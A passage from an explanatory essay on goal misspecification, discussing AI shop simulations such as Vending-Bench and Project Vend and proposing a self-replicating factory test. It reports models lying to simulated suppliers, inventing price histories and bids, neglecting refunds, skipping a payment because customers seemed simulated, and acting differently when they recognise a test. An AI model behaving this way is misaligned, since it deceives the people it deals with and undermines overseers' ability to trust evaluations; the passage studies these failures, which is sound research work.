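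Similar instructions to make money led one model to give its goods away and another to invent price histories, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference. A model interprets instructions through what it learned in training, which may include a habit of pleasing customers, business stories or a strong tendency to pursue high scores. This makes it hard in practice to separate the two readings of the paperclip argument, one about a badly written goal and the other about a goal that training produced. In the shop experiments, people wrote a narrow goal, and training influenced how far the models would go to achieve it.

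The wording of the instructions still matters, because some versions of Vending-Bench told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. One could argue that this permits lying to a simulated supplier, just as the rules of poker permit bluffing. One could also argue that an honest employee would not take such an order literally, and that customers will certainly give AI systems careless orders. The second argument is more relevant to misspecified goals, because the worry is what happens when people forget to state the limits.

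Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The AI researcher Henry Shevlin, quoted in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), said that today's models understand their situation well, including when people are training or testing them. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, or it may behave worse because it thinks no real people are involved, as Claude Fable 5 did when it reasoned that it could skip a payment since the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". TechRepublic likewise cautions that Claude Opus 5's invented supplier bids and neglected refunds do not prove that it would treat a real business this way.

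Shevlin expected models to be harder to corrupt after the final stages of safety training. The September results are a reason not to rely on this, because Andon Labs used commercially available models from three companies and all three models lied to suppliers.

### Tests closer to grey goo

None of these agents controlled machines that could copy themselves, and the shop simulations limit growth in ways that an unlimited production goal would not. In Vending-Bench 2, the model has one machine, a limited number of customers and a deadline. People made the decision to expand Project Vend to other cities.

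A more direct test would give an agent a simulated factory that can build more factories, an order of fixed size, and a supply of material that belongs to somebody else. Under Hall's rule, an order a thousand times the size of one factory requires nine generations of copying, or 512 factories. An agent that continued for 15 generations would have 32,768 factories, so researchers could measure how far it had overshot. They could then remove the limit on the order and see whether the agent asked before taking other people's material and stopped when told to.

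The case for worrying about output maximisers would be stronger if more capable models expanded further, took the material and worked around the order to stop. It would be weaker if capable models from several companies asked what the products were for and stopped once they had met a reasonable need. Researchers would also have to vary the wording of the instructions. If adding a sentence about limits fixed the problem, the fault would lie mainly in the instructions, and manufacturers could correct it easily. The training would more likely be the cause if the problem persisted under every wording, as some of the failures in BioBlue did despite the hint about balance.

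The simulation would still not show whether the agent believed that anything was at stake. Andon Labs could study this by giving the same model the same instructions in its real and simulated shops. If the model cheated simulated customers but paid real ones their refunds, its conduct in Vending-Bench would look more like play. If it cheated both, the simulations would be a stronger warning.
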